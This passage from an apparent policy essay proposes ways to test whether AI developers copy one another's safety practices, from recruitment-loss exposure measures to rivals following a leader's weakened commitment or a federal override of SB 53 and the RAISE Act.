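Amodei says rivals adopt a practice after candidates turn them down for lacking it. If he is right, companies that lost more candidates this way should adopt it sooner than companies that lost fewer, which researchers could test.

Researchers could measure a company's exposure much as Perkins and Neumayer did for countries that export cars. For company *i*, they would sum *h_ik* × *s_k* over all rivals *k*, where *h_ik* is the number of candidates who turned down *i* for *k*, and *s_k* is the strength of *k*'s practice. They would also have to allow for laws, pledges and how close each company is to the frontier. Anthropic presumably knows much of *h_ik* for its own recruits, but a study relying only on its account would have the same weakness as Amodei's.

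A leader's retreat would be just as informative. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a report from GovAI, warns that one company's defection could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or that standards could erode through small increases in risk. If a rival cited Anthropic's change and soon weakened the same promise, while still doing everything the law required, that would be good evidence that it had been following Anthropic.

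Congress may unintentionally provide the best test of why developers publish frameworks. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing their requirements, developers could stop publishing frameworks without breaking any state law. Those that continued would have some other reason, which might be Anthropic's example, customer demand, EU rules or the promises made at Seoul.
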